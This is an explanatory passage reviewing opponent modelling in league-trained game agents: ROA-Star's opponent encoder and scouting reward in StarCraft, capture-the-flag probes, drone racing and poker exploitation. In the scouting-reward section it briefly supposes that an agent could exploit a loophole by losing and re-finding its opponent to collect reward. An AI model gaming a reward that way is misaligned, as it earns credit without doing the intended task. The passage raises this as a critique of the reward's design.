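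Two experiments with the rebuilt AlphaStar support this view. In one, it played opponents that each followed a fixed strategy, and it usually built the same technology buildings in the same order regardless of the opponent. In the other, Huang and colleagues recorded its LSTM memory during 150 matches against each of four opponents. They reduced the memory states to two dimensions and coloured each point by opponent, but the colours did not separate clearly at any stage of the match.

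The plot is weaker evidence than the building orders. AlphaStar also has to use its memory to keep track of its own economy and army, and these could determine where a point appears even if the memory contains good information about the opponent. A probe like the readout that Liu and colleagues trained in smaller games would be a better test, but DeepMind does not report one for AlphaStar.

On balance, the published evidence suggests that the agents play a generally safe strategy and react to enemy units that happen to come into view. But much of this evidence comes from a copy with far less training than the original. Huang and colleagues trained their version for ten days, or about 9.5 billion steps. They estimate that one of the original main agents trained for about 190 billion, twenty times as many.

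### An encoder for the hidden part of the map

Huang and colleagues' system, ROA-Star, adds an explicit estimate of the opponent to AlphaStar's league. They trained the estimator separately, on 120,938 recorded matches between strong human players. Each recording contains everything both players did, so it provides the correct answers for training the estimator to infer what one player could not see.

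The estimator has two parts. An *encoder* receives only what the player has seen of the enemy so far, and summarises it in a vector $h_t$. A *decoder* then uses this vector to predict

- how many units and buildings of each type the opponent has, including those in production
- which technologies the opponent is researching
- whether important buildings are in the opponent's own base or hidden somewhere else on the map.

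Training minimises

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{q(h_t \mid o_{\le t})}\left[\log p(y_t \mid h_t)\right] + \beta\, KL\left(q(h_t \mid o_{\le t}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,1)\right)$$

where $o_{\le t}$ is what the player has seen up to time $t$, $y_t$ is the truth about the opponent, $q$ is the encoder and $p$ is the decoder. The first term is high when the decoder gives the truth a low probability. (In practice, Huang and colleagues use a variant of it that pays more attention to rare cases.) The second term penalises the encoder for moving its vectors away from a standard bell curve, which limits how much detail they can hold.

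Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and gave its vector to every agent in the league as an extra input. On 3,000 recordings it had not trained on, the estimator's average precision was 0.73 for technologies under research and 0.75 for buildings hidden away from the base. Average precision is 1 for a perfect predictor and close to 0 for one that guesses about rare events.

They also recorded the vectors in matches against the same four opponents used for the memory plot. After 30 seconds the opponents had built only workers, and their points were mixed together. At three minutes the opponents had chosen different technologies but had similar armies, and the points partly overlapped. By six minutes the points formed four distinct groups, which shows that enough information to separate these four strategies was available by then. Comparing this result with the rebuilt AlphaStar's memory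 would be unfair, because the encoder receives nothing about the agent's own side and has trained specifically to describe the enemy.

The estimate describes what the opponent has, but the agent still has to infer the opponent's plan. In the example with the rusher and the bluffer, both players have an early military building. The decoder can tell them apart only by predicting how many soldiers are out of sight, which it learned to do from what strong human players usually do after building one. An exploiter that plays unlike any person could mislead the decoder. The encoder stays frozen during league training, so it cannot learn the habits of new league members, although the policy can learn to use the encoder's vectors differently.

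### Paying an agent to scout

ROA-Star also rewards agents for finding out what the opponent is doing. At each moment, the decoder gives a probability $P_t^{(i)}$ to each possible fact $i$ about the opponent, and $y_t^{(i)}$ is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it isn't. The estimator's error is

$$H(t) = -\sum_i y_t^{(i)} \log P_t^{(i)}$$

and every 30 seconds the agent receives

$$r_t^{\text{scout}} = \max\left(H(t) - H(t_{\min}),\, 0\right)$$

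where $t_{\min}$ is the moment in the next 30 seconds at which the error is lowest. If the error is 4 at the start and falls to 2.5 after a scout reaches the enemy base, the agent earns 1.5. If the error only rises, it earns nothing. Huang and colleagues do not penalise increases, because opponents become harder to predict as a match goes on.

Unlike agents trained only to win, ROA-Star's agents also earn reward for information that makes no difference to their play, but this gives them a reason to scout early in training, before they know how to use what they find. The formula has some loopholes, because an attack that reveals the opponent's army reduces the error just as a scouting trip does, and an agent could lose track of its opponent and earn reward for finding it again.

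The reward had the intended effect. In 2,000 matches against an agent without opponent modelling, an agent with it found new enemy buildings much sooner.

Huang and colleagues then tested both agents, each after five days of training, against four opponents that always followed the same strategy.

| Opponent's strategy | Win rate without opponent modelling | Win rate with opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|
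| Attack with Void Rays, which are flying ships | 54% | 60% |
| Invisible fighters from a shrine hidden outside the base | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers, ground units that learn to teleport | 22% | 52% |
| Attack with Disruptors, which fire explosive shots | 48% | 58% |

Most of the evidence is in the third row. The researchers do not say how many matches they used for this comparison, but in their tournaments each pair of agents played 100. Over 100 matches, chance could easily produce a difference of six points, but not one of 30.

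The agents' buildings help to explain the improvement. Both agents usually built a Stargate, which makes flying units, and then a Robotics Facility, which makes ground machines. The agent with opponent modelling adapted to its opponent's strategy as early as its first technology building, starting more often with the Robotics Facility when it faced Stalkers. Against the invisible fighters, it built more Forges and more cannons, which can detect them.

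The experiment does not show how much of this is due to the encoder. The agent with opponent modelling had both the encoder's vector and the scouting reward, while the other agent had neither. Better scouting alone might have produced the same result, since an agent that sees more of the enemy base can react to more of it. Training an agent with the reward but not the vector would help separate the two effects.

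### Exploiters with an assigned strategy

ROA-Star also changes the exploiters by giving most of them a fixed $z$ to follow until their next reset. Some refine strategies with which the main agent often wins. Others receive strategies that the main agent executes badly, so that the league includes plans it would otherwise lack. Huang and colleagues call these exploiters "goal-conditioned". The goal is a build order, and all of these exploiters still receive reward for winning.

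AlphaStar's reward for following a build order taught unusual strategies poorly, because an agent could score well by making the common units on the list and leaving out the few that defined the strategy. ROA-Star rewards the exploiter for each correct item until its first mistake, and trains it directly towards the item it should have made. On six rarely used strategies, exploiters with AlphaStar's reward never completed the build order reliably, and their measured precision on the last item was zero. With ROA-Star's method, that precision was between 0.50 and 0.80.

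The training of TStarBot-X, an earlier successor to AlphaStar, was also meant to produce more varied exploiters. According to Huang and colleagues, it reset the exploiters to several networks, each trained on different human matches.

After ten days of training, Huang and colleagues tested the main agents of ROA-Star and their rebuilt AlphaStar against every player in both leagues. ROA-Star's average win rate was 84.1% and its lowest against any player was 44%, compared with 70.2% and 1% for the rebuilt AlphaStar. Both systems used the same amount of computing power, so this is good evidence that the changes help at that scale. The researchers did not test DeepMind's original agent, so how ROA-Star would do against it is unclear.

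### Twenty matches against the same person

Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, each played 20 matches against ROA-Star after it had trained for 50 days. Each played ten matches on one day and ten about a week later, all on the same map. Between matches they could watch recordings and plan their next approach, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses.

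| Player | ROA-Star's wins | Player's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 10 | 10 |

ROA-Star led all three players at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. Huang and colleagues conclude that it is robust because no player found a strategy that beat it every time. But if ROA-Star led Jieshi and MacSed early on and finished tied with them, it must have lost more of the later matches than it won. The final scores therefore overstate how well it would do against a player who already knew how it played.

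The professionals could carry what they learned from one match to the next, but ROA-Star's encoder retains nothing between matches. It can detect that the current opponent is building Stalkers, but it can't use earlier matches to establish that this player tends to build them. It estimates only the opponent's strategy in the current match, whereas the professionals were estimating ROA-Star's policy.

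### What capture-the-flag agents know

People also used repeated play to beat agents in a three-dimensional version of capture the flag. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents together in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to take the flag from each other's base and carry it home, and tagging an opponent sends them back to their base. The agents saw only the pixels on their screen and the game's points. For each match, the trainer chose a new map and drew teammates and opponents of similar skill from the 30 agents.

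Their population could contain differences in goals that AlphaStar's league lacks. Each agent had its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and these rewards changed during training. One agent might therefore have had more reason than another to chase opponents. However, agents that lost too often copied the rewards of better ones, so the differences had to survive selection for winning.

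Jaderberg and colleagues used 200 yes-or-no questions to test what the agents' recurrent memory contained. The questions covered 40 features of the game, each at five times from the recent past to the near future. For example, they asked whether the agent had the flag, whether it had seen its teammate recently and whether it would soon be in the opponent's base. They trained a linear probe for each question on 4.5 million game situations and tested it on matches not used in its training. They also probed a network with random weights, a comparison missing from the goofspiel experiment.

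In one test, the probe predicted whether both flags were away from their bases with nobody carrying them. It scored 91% for the trained agent and 70% for an agent trained by self-play. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 50%. Some facts had their own neuron, and one neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. The agents learned about their own base first, then about the opponent's base and picking up flags, and later about tagging and their teammate's situation.

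The features that Jaderberg and colleagues describe concern the situation in the match. A neuron indicating that a teammate has the flag doesn't show whether that teammate usually attacks or defends, or what it is rewarded for. The researchers also sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 behaviours, such as following a teammate or waiting in the enemy base. They did this with a separate network, so it is not evidence that the agents classified one another.

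The agents played well with people they had never met, and a team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per match than a team of two people. Their success with strangers could come from a good estimate of each teammate, but a player can also help a stranger without knowing their habits, by keeping track of the flags and everyone's position.

Two professional game testers then tried to find weaknesses in a pair of agents. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, they could win consistently by drawing the agents' favourite routes and coordinating to avoid them. The agents kept using the same routes anyway. On maps that changed every match, the testers won only 25% of the time, with 6.3% draws. The agents' habits were much harder to exploit when the testers could not tie them to particular places.

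### Leagues in 2025 and 2026

Recent leagues cover a wider range of games. For example, *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a league for the card game Coup, in which new main exploiters start from random weights because there is no collection of human matches to imitate.

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a league to train racing drones against past versions of themselves, drones trained alone and drones trained in fixed groups. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the league-trained drones finished more often than any others, and their average lap took 4.96 seconds, compared with 4.93 for drones trained alone. Drones trained in a fixed group avoided one another almost perfectly, but when copies of a single member raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the race on average.

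The league-trained drones also raced a Swiss champion and avoided most collisions. Each drone receives its rivals' positions and speeds and has an LSTM memory, so it could learn a rival's style during a race. But Geles and colleagues found that the drones kept similar safety margins whether they were ahead or behind, which suggests that they fly safely in general.

League training does not guarantee that a policy is safe against every opponent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers froze a league-trained agent in a two-player game and trained an exploiter against it. The exploiter succeeded 94% of the time, although the overall results suggested that league methods can make policies more robust.

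The difference between recognising an opponent and playing safe is clearer in poker. In two-player poker, a Nash equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against anyone, so a player can be safe without learning anything about the opponent. But this strategy does not take full advantage of an opponent who bluffs too often or folds too easily. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained an agent to exploit such mistakes in Kuhn and Leduc poker, two very small versions of the game. The agent trained against a league made up of its own past versions and programs with deliberate flaws, such as playing too aggressively or too cautiously. One part of its network processes every previous hand against the current opponent, including any cards the opponent revealed.

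In Leduc poker, the agent won about 1.0 big blind (the standard unit of betting) per hand against the flawed opponents, while an agent trained only in a league won 0.5. In Kuhn poker, the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the previous hands from the first agent, its winnings fell by about half, so it uses the opponent's past play to choose its own. The StarCraft and capture-the-flag results show this less directly.

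The agent also did well against flawed programs it had not met in training, and stayed close to equilibrium play against strong opponents. Murgoci and colleagues infer that it had learned general features of opponents instead of memorising each program. Like the fixed opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, these programs have no goals for the agent to infer.
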